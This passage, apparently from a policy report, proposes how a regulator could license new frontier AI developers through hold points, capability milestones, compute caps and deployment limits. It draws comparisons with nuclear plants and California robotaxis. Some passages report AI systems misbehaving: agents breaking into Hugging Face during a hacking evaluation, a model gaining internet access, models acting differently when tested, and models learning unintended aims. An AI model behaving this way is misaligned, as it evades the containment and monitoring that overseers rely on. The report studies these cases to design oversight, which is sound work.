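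The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island showed that even low-power tests can create lasting obligations. It received a low-power licence in 1985, but the local county refused to take part in evacuation planning. By the time the NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant. The plant never sold electricity commercially, but the tests had made the reactor radioactive and so more expensive to dismantle.

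### Five gates for an AI developer

Like pouring concrete or loading fuel, some steps in an AI project change the danger or make a mistake harder to undo.

| Gate | Main hazard beyond it | Evidence available | What refusal would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The developer builds a model that it cannot contain or protect from theft | Security tests, a practice shutdown, results from smaller models and forecasts for the large one | The developer may go on with smaller experiments while it fixes the fault |
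| During the run | Dangerous abilities appear earlier than expected, or the model acts on outside systems | Training measurements, tests on saved copies and logs of the model's actions | Training pauses, or restarts from an earlier copy |
| Before internal use | The model gets access to company code and passwords and helps to build its successor | Full tests of the finished model and a safety case for its use by staff | The model stays in an isolated test environment |
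| Before public release | Strangers misuse the model, and its faults affect many people at once | Expert attempts to misuse it, tests of its safeguards and the record of its use by staff | Staff may keep using the model, but the company cannot sell it |
| Before release of weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Tests without safeguards and after further training, plus the record of the public service | The company can still sell access through its own servers |

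At the first gate, the regulator knows little about a newcomer's future model and even less about the company, but it can still check containment. An outside team can try to copy a dummy set of weights, and an inspector can order a halt without warning and time it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's frontier training has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A newcomer need not match that time, but it should have measured how long its own cutoff takes.

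The closest equivalent to first concrete comes even earlier, when the developer signs a contract with a data centre and designs its network. If the design lets hundreds of people access the weights, the developer will be reluctant to change it after paying for the machines. The model's design can also limit later options. Some models do much of their reasoning in text that people or monitoring software can read. A developer that chose a method without readable reasoning would lose that kind of monitoring and might have to retrain the model to get it back. The regulator should review both designs before the developer commits to them.

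Stopping training at every check would waste a lot of money. A developer that rents 20,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each pays $1.2 million a day whether it uses them or not, so a three-month review with the chips idle would cost about $108 million. Training can usually continue while evaluators test a saved copy of the model, known as a checkpoint. The rule could forbid the developer from training past the next checkpoint until it has acceptable results from the last one. The developer should stop training at once if the model does something outside the plan, such as reaching a system it was not meant to reach.

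A regulator should set hold points in both main parts of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, often while using tools and running code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would create a hold point during training, and it would apply to OpenAI itself.

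A gate at internal use matters even though no customer is involved, because a model working for staff may write the company's software and run its experiments, so it can do damage without being released. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while the company was evaluating their hacking skills. Because testing comes before the internal gate, a regulator should approve the test environment at the first gate and check it again before any test of dangerous abilities.

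By the time of public release, the regulator has a record of how the company handled the model. It can compare the forecasts with the results and see how quickly staff reported problems. It might also allow a limited release first. Under the provisional licence described earlier, a newcomer could not publish the weights of a model near the frontier, so the final hold point, before weights are published, would matter only once it had a full licence. Tests at that point have to assume that users will remove every safeguard.

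### Published schemes

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would create three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if its changes did not make the model significantly more capable.

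These licences divide the industry by activity and do not give a new developer a route from limited to full permission, although applicants for a training licence would have to present plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down. A data centre exactly at the compute licence's threshold would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so many operators would need that licence even though they could not host a frontier run on their own.

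ControlAI would ban some AI abilities regardless of a company's licence. For instance, AI systems would not be allowed to surpass people at general tasks or to improve other AI systems. The second ban would stop work already under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) acknowledged that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building AI.

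The researcher Shahar Avin's blueprint in *AI Regulation* is much closer to a series of hold points. Before training, the developer estimates the risk from the abilities it expects the model to have. It needs permission to train a high-risk model, and training a very high-risk one would be a serious crime. A developer with permission first trains a minimal version and sends it to an outside evaluator, then trains larger versions and submits checkpoints along the way. Further checks take place when the developer trains the model for particular tasks and before deployment.

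If a check during training finds unexpected dangerous behaviour, the developer must stop, tell the regulator, publish a careful warning and fund research into the problem. This is a heavy burden for a newcomer with one product, and it gives the company a reason not to test thoroughly. Using outside evaluators reduces that temptation, as long as the developer cannot choose the most lenient ones.

In Avin's last stage, the developer alone controls the model for some years, and then an auditor reassesses it based on experience and on how society has changed. The model becomes open source if the auditor finds it safe, and passes to a national body or an international group if it is dangerous. The waiting period is modelled on drug patents, which eventually expire and let other companies make the drug. It would give the regulator years of evidence before an irreversible release, although the model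 may be obsolete by then.

The small first model in Avin's plan serves the same purpose as low-power testing. It helps only if dangers appear gradually as models grow. Avin's list of threats that the blueprint does not cover includes a model that becomes deceptive without warning between one size and the next.

### Setting a capability milestone

Gates at fixed points in a project can miss a sudden gain in ability. A capability milestone addresses this because it applies at any stage. To set one, a regulator would start with a particular harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and ask what a model would have to do to make that harm much easier to cause. The regulator would then choose tasks that represent those steps and have experts attempt them for comparison. Evaluators should give the model good tools and several tries, since a careless test would understate its ability.

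The trigger has to be set below the dangerous level because every test has a margin of error. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the test contains 40 such tasks, treated as independent and equally hard. If the trigger is 20 successes, a model exactly at the dangerous level will fall short about 44% of the time. With a trigger of 14, it will fall short only about 2% of the time. The lower trigger also causes more false alarms, since a model that can complete only a quarter of such tasks would reach it about 10% of the time. These false alarms do little harm if reaching the trigger leads only to a closer examination. An automatic ban would need a higher trigger or a longer test.

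Companies already use milestones. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that month. It was right to act on preliminary evidence, because waiting for certainty would have let training continue past the point of danger. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and interpreted the results itself, which a regulator should not let a new developer do.

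A milestone based on a fixed set of tasks is also not very informative once most models can complete all of them. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out its evidence. These problems are part of the appeal of a measure that does not depend on any list of tasks.

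### The argument over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

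In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores and proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up.

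OpenAI's first proposed limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company named no figure for the limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for breaking it. In licensing terms, OpenAI has proposed a hold point and a general idea of its release criteria, but has not said who would authorise release.

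Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

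His comparison of OpenAI's models illustrates the point. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A licensing regulator that set a limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting the more capable o3 through. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

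Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan thinks developers could also cheat with almost no drawback, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

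*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could cheat a perplexity limit by making a model look less capable than it is. A model that never uses the letter Z could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would spot that. A subtler trick might be to make the model treat one common word, which accounts for 1% of tokens, as a million times less likely than it should. The average loss would rise by about 0.14 and perplexity by about 15%, but the model would otherwise be almost as capable as before. To uncover the hidden capability, an auditor would need to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model briefly.

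Pachocki himself raised four problems. Scores are hard to compare across companies, they do not correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make scores comparable by using a shared set of texts. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance suddenly when it was lifted or when somebody stole the methods. They also think further training of existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and could grow into a broader standard.

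That case for perplexity concerns slowing down the whole industry. A regulator deciding about one newcomer needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous in particular hands, and perplexity is a poor guide to that. It would be more useful as an early warning, because loss can be measured throughout pretraining, long before anybody can test the finished model. A newcomer could forecast its loss at the first gate. If the actual loss came out much lower, the newcomer would have to explain the difference to the regulator and undergo an extra round of tests. Deliberately making the loss look higher would then gain little, because the later gates would still test the finished model.

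Those gates need the other measures Kaplan suggests: the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Stored-up progress is also a worry with a single developer, because a company held at a gate for six months may return with much better methods than the ones it described. ONR has operators define the work that each hold point covers. Permission to pass an AI hold point should likewise cover a stated plan and expire if the developer substantially changes that plan.

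### The companies' own gates

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It isolates the model during research, monitors it closely during staff use and protects against misuse after release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

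OpenAI's gates resemble ONR's more closely, since a model should pass only if the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days whatever the company has learned, unless the company chooses to extend it. But it targets the use that may matter most, a model helping to build the next one. A fixed period is also hard to fudge because its length is easy to check, whereas a manager under pressure can persuade a review committee that a model is ready. A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and requiring evidence at the end of it. Kaplan similarly proposes using his measures alongside Amodei's plan for the period after a model finishes training.

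Both companies can change their rules at any time. Their gates are like ONR's derived hold points, but without a regulator to enforce them. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop anyway. It paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September after one gained limited internet access, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". A newcomer with one model and a few months of cash would find such a pause much harder to afford. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. If a newcomer did the same, the regulator would have a source of evidence other than the company.

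### Where the comparison with reactors fails

A reactor's operator can hold it at 5% power, take measurements, go up to 20% and come down again, and physicists can predict fairly well what will happen at each level. An AI developer cannot set a model's abilities in this way. It chooses the data, computing power and rewards, then has to test the model to find out what it can do. Users may later discover abilities that the tests missed, or add new ones with better tools. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

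Giving a strong model to only a few users limits how many people use it but leaves its abilities unchanged, so it is not equivalent to testing a reactor at low power. A smaller model would be weaker, but it is a different model, so its test results may not apply to the larger one. Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. An AI regulator should therefore place less weight on a passed test than ONR can, and more on containment, which protects people even when predictions based on tests are wrong.

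In some respects, hold points are easier to use for AI than for reactors. Evaluators can run a thousand copies of a model at once and test them under conditions that no one would try on a reactor. A developer can also undo recent training by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which a builder can't do with poured concrete. These advantages last only while the weights stay inside the company and the model has not acted on the outside world, which is another reason to be strictest about containment at the first gate.

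### Delay and routine approval

ONR's three months are a small part of a project like Hinkley Point C, where more than four years passed between the licence and the first concrete for nuclear safety, but they would be far too long for an AI developer. The provisional licence proposed earlier gives a developer 12 months before it must apply for a full one. Four three-month reviews, one for each gate before the release of weights, would take up all 12 months if the developer had to wait for each one.

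Most of the review should therefore happen before the developer reaches the hold point. The regulator could settle the release criteria and examine the security design while the developer prepares, then take perhaps two weeks to check the final results. If the regulator missed its deadline, the hold should remain, but the regulator should have to explain the delay and the developer should be able to go to court, as with a late decision on a full licence.

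Faster reviews carry the opposite risk, that officials approve everything. Suppose 5% of the models that reach a gate are not ready, and use the earlier figures of 9 for the harm from releasing an unready model and 1 for the benefit of releasing a ready one. A review that catches half of the unready models prevents an expected harm of 0.225 per model reviewed, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. If tired reviewers catch only one unready model in 20, the figure falls to 0.0225, and even a short delay may do more harm than the review prevents.

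Sensible developers wait until they can meet the criteria before they apply, so a gate can have a high approval rate without being a formality. The regulator could check the gate better by picking some approvals at random and having a second team repeat the review from the original evidence. If the second team often finds serious faults, the first reviews are too weak. If it almost never finds any, and the first reviews rarely find any either, the regulator could drop that gate for developers with a good record and spend the time on newcomers.

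## What would a cap on training compute achieve?

A regulator can cap a new developer's training compute before anyone knows what its model will be able to do, so a cap is one of the few conditions that could apply from the first day of a provisional licence.

Most existing rules on training compute set thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties but may keep training, whereas a cap forbids it to go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Those caps would bind every developer, while a cap in a provisional licence would bind only the new developer, until the regulator raised it.

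A cap is also blunter than a hold point, because it rules out every run above the limit, however good the developer's evidence.

### Estimating training compute

Pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token of text. About two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only the active ones:

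training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) operations, or about 10²⁶. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting them would cost about $170 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

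### What should the cap count?

As with hold points, the regulator should add up every run that goes into a model. A cap on all of a company's training in a year would be easier to check against data-centre bills, but it would also count failed runs and safety experiments. A developer with 30,000 chips would use up a yearly allowance of 10²⁶ in 96 days and could train nothing more until the next year.

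A cap should count all the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts, at about two operations per active parameter per token, and then learns from them at the usual six. If the model in the example generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, that would add 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cap on pretraining alone would miss this compute, which can replace some of the pretraining. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model, according to an analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI.

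The computing used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes to train another, is harder to count. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must include this computing when they measure a model against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. A developer could avoid the count by buying the data from another company. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes limits on the share of computing that companies spend on research, would have them agree not to buy AI-generated data. A newcomer could instead declare its purchases and estimate the computing used to generate the data.

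Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can save even more compute. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Under the EU guidelines, a distilled model's total includes the compute that went into the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That is reasonable for a threshold, but under a cap it would ban newcomers from distilling any model trained above the limit, even to make a tiny and harmless one. A separate permission to distil from such models would be more precise.

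The EU has a different rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. The law firm Freshfields explains that such a company normally counts as the provider of a new model only if its own work uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The start-up described earlier added one part in 300,000, so it would be far below that threshold even if its work gave the model a dangerous skill.

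Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, through longer reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model used enough compute when answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include this compute. Counting it toward the cap would not work well, though, because total use grows with the number of customers. A popular homework helper might exceed the cap while a dangerous model with one user stayed below it. A better rule would limit the compute used on each task to the highest level at which evaluators had tested the model.

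### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. Under a two-year-old cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could then train a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the regulator set the cap. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.

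Eight months is close to an estimate of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Newer estimates imply that the compute needed is falling faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale, and its main method implies a fall of about sixfold a year. Ho's best guess in February 2026, which also covers training after pretraining, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

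| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Effective compute under a fixed cap after 18 months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (Ho's low end) | 12 months | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 2.8-fold (the illustration) | 8 months | 4.8 times | 8 times |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 32 times | 100 times |
| Fiftyfold (Ho's high end) | 2.1 months | 350 times | 2,500 times |

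Ho considers the evidence poor, because companies rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. He also thinks much of the gain comes from better data, not better algorithms.

A developer under a cap might progress more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. One earlier estimate put ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but progress may have been as little as 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute is fixed, abilities might eventually stagnate, or researchers might get better at using small runs.

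A newcomer can copy methods that others have already found and learn from their models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls about 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold. In a comment on the paper, a reader objects that the results depend heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used far more compute than they needed. This is a good reason to doubt this estimate as a measure of progress at the frontier. But a newcomer can still overtake a wasteful predecessor with much less compute, and a cap has to allow for that. Tenfold a year seems a sensible planning figure for now, if the regulator checks it against new models every few months.

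Even on the day it is set, a cap can allow one model and block another that is about equally capable. Ho notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which would put Grok 4 at about 3.3 × 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed GPT-5 and blocked Grok 4.

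### First filter or main control?

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advised against using training compute alone. It concluded that, if lawmakers use compute, it may work best as a first filter for finding, with little effort, the developers that deserve closer attention.

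They accept that compute has real advantages. Researchers have fairly well-established ways to measure it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and data-centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. But they list five weaknesses:

- models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts;
- more efficient methods can soon make a threshold out of date;
- the figure does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it;
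- developers are moving computing from training to use;
- distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounting.

Bommasani and colleagues' objections to thresholds apply more strongly to a cap. A threshold that is too low causes unnecessary paperwork, but a cap that is too low can stop a company's main project. A cap that is too high may lead people to think that everything below it is safe.

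Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to rely on compute more heavily, mainly because a rule based on compute can apply before there is a model to test or steal. He expects such a rule to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each. He would start by requiring notice of large training runs, then add risk assessments and perhaps approval in advance. Auditors would get usage reports from the largest data centres, and only companies that accepted oversight could build up large numbers of advanced chips.

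Belfield assumes that more computing will remain the main source of progress, and he says his proposals would be less compelling if methods improved a great deal. Tenfold improvement a year weakens his case, but the argument about timing still holds for a newcomer. Bommasani and colleagues see more promise in thresholds based on tested risks. Their position is closer to Belfield's than it looks, because his approvals would depend on evidence about each run, which makes them more like hold points than caps.

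### Enforcing a cap

A regulator could check a cap through the developer's own declarations, cloud providers' records or controls built into chips.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | EU developers must report models that reach, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations | An independent technical check |
| Cloud providers' records | Providers already log chip types and hours for billing | Totals across providers, and data on chips the developer owns |
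| Identity checks on cloud customers | A lapsed American order on foreign customers set a precedent | Coordination between providers |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Published designs, and usage counters in some current chips | Working prototypes that resist tampering, and years of production |

Under the EU's rules, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and must explain how it calculated its training compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

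Cloud records are the most useful check available now. The bill for the run in the example would show 69 million chip-hours, but this would not prove that the developer had stayed under 10²⁶ operations, because it might have got more work out of each chip. At a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could in theory have done 2.5 × 10²⁶. A cap written in hours on a named type of chip would be easier to check, though less exact. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total nears a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A licence could also require the provider to cut the newcomer off at the cap. The newcomer would also have to list every provider it used and any chips it owned.

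Chips with a cryptographic licence would enforce the cap themselves. The regulator would sign a digital permit for a set amount of computing or a set period, and each chip would check the signature and stop when the permit ran out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

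They are confident that some version is feasible but say that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the chips were in use. A regulator that issued its first provisional licences in 2027 could not rely on these chips.

A dishonest developer might train at a hidden site, or divide the work among many small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 or more H100 chips (a common Nvidia model) unless somebody is hiding them, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. If the regulator lowered the cap to 10²⁵ to keep up with better methods, a site with only 1,000 chips could break it in the same time. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that limits on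 training work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the limit are not dangerous.

### Fixed and moving caps for a newcomer

The best reason to cap a new developer's training compute is that the developer has no record of handling large models. A cap limits how much damage the developer's first large model can do if the company turns out to be careless. It also offers some protection if someone steals the model during training, because the thief gets a weaker model.

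A cap also holds back safe newcomers. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. If a regulator capped a newcomer at 10²⁶ when the leaders' largest runs were also 10²⁶, the leaders could be training with eight times as much by the end of an 18-month provisional licence. If the newcomer's methods were as good as theirs and the compute needed for the same performance fell tenfold a year, the newcomer would take about 11 months to close that gap. If the compute needed halved only every eight months, it would take two years. Faster progress in methods therefore makes a fixed cap less of a handicap for a safe newcomer, but also less effective against an unsafe one.

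The cap can quickly lose its value. In the earlier calculation, a limited licence was worthwhile for applicants with at least a 64% chance of being ready. If better methods let the capped model do a third of the full harm instead of a tenth, that threshold rises to 86%, close to the 90% needed for a full licence. The capped model's benefit might not rise with its harm, because customers will compare it with incumbents' stronger models.

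A moving cap would keep the newcomer closer to the leaders. The regulator could set it at a third of the largest training run by any fully licensed developer, which would leave the newcomer about six months behind if methods improved tenfold a year. The newcomer would then be building the kind of model that other companies had already trained and tested. But the cap would rise whenever the leaders trained something bigger, even if they were being reckless, and the newcomer's own security might be no better than before. The leaders would also have a reason to understate how much compute they used, to hold back a rival. And if they switched to smaller but more capable models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, a cap based on their latest models would fall while abilities rose.

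The regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting the cap at the size of the largest training run that a licensed developer had completed at least six months earlier, with a fixed upper limit that it reviewed twice a year. AI Futures Project suggests a similar delay for another purpose, allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months before. A delay gives the regulator time to see what went wrong at other companies before a newcomer attempts a run of the same size.

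Even a moving cap is worth keeping only until the newcomer has trained and tested one substantial model. After that, the regulator has evidence about the company and can decide on larger runs at hold points. The first step need not be slow. A run of 10²⁵ operations on the same 30,000 chips would cost about $17 million and take about ten days, so most of the delay would come from testing the model and reviewing the results.

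## What would limits on deployment achieve?

A deployment limit restricts what a newcomer may do with a model it has built, whereas a compute cap restricts which model it can build. The regulator can therefore base a deployment limit on abilities that evaluators have already measured. A licence could limit at least seven aspects of deployment.

| Limit on | Harm it reduces | How a regulator could measure it | How a developer could defeat its purpose |
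|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Faults that affect many people at once | Active people each month, including those who reach the model through other companies' products | Sell one account to a business whose app has millions of users |
| Type of customer | Deliberate misuse by strangers | Identity checks, with the regulator repeating a random sample | Approve resellers, or take customers' word for who they are |
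| Dangerous functions | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Experts try to obtain the forbidden help by their own methods | Block the requests used in known tests and little else |
| An agent's freedom to act | Damage done before a person notices | Longest run without human approval, and which actions need it | Let users approve everything in advance |
| Live internet access | Attacks on outside systems | Outside testers try to reach the internet from the model's environment | Remove the direct connection but leave an indirect one |
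| Copies running at once | Fast, coordinated action that staff cannot follow | Server logs and total output per second | Run fewer copies at higher speed |
| Release of weights | Misuse that nobody can stop | Searches for published copies, and checks on who holds the others | Give the weights to hundreds of "research partners" |

A cap on users resembles the deposit cap on a new British bank, but it gives much weaker protection. A bank holding £50,000 of deposits cannot lose more than £50,000 of its customers' money, whereas a single user with a capable model could attack thousands of companies. A user cap works best against harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Limits on who can use a model and what it can do are more effective against serious misuse.

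A regulator can easily require a person to approve an agent's actions, but it is hard to make that approval meaningful. A person who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The regulator could test the person's checking by planting a few harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the person refuses.

### California's driverless cars

For years, California has let companies deploy driverless cars in steps. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial service. The DMV tightened the system on 28 April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,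 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to test their self-driving cars throughout the range of roads and conditions where they intend to operate. This makes it harder for a company to test in a quiet suburb and then operate in a city centre. Companies must also certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside that range. An AI licence could similarly require the developer to enforce a deployment limit through its servers, so that compliance does not depend on customers following the terms of use.

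In California, autonomous vehicle companies must apply again if they make any of seven kinds of change, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026). For cars, the application requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 miles of driving. An AI developer that gives its model a new tool, or lets it work for a day instead of an hour, has likewise changed what the regulator approved, even if the weights are the same.

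The rules are less clear about the final decision. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes is undefined in the rules. This lets the DMV refuse a company that has driven the required miles but learned little from them, but it also leaves newcomers unsure how much evidence they will need.

### Cruise in 2023

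Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had reached the last stage when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), another vehicle hit the pedestrian, who fell into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

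Cruise met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the full video. The DMV learned about the movement from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds.

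The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could continue working on the fault. The crash had happened under the commercial permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might behave the same way. A regulator of AI should likewise be able to move a developer back several stages, and to use evidence from one stage in decisions about another. Cruise never returned to commercial driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

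The stages had one large gap, which was the expansion of paid rides. San Francisco had asked California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates those rides separately, to expand the service in increments, but the commission approved an unlimited expansion. San Francisco's City Attorney objected to that decision again after the suspension (*City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise had agreed. This reduced the number of cars that could fail but didn't correct how they behaved after a crash. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operation in bad weather.

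### What miles can prove

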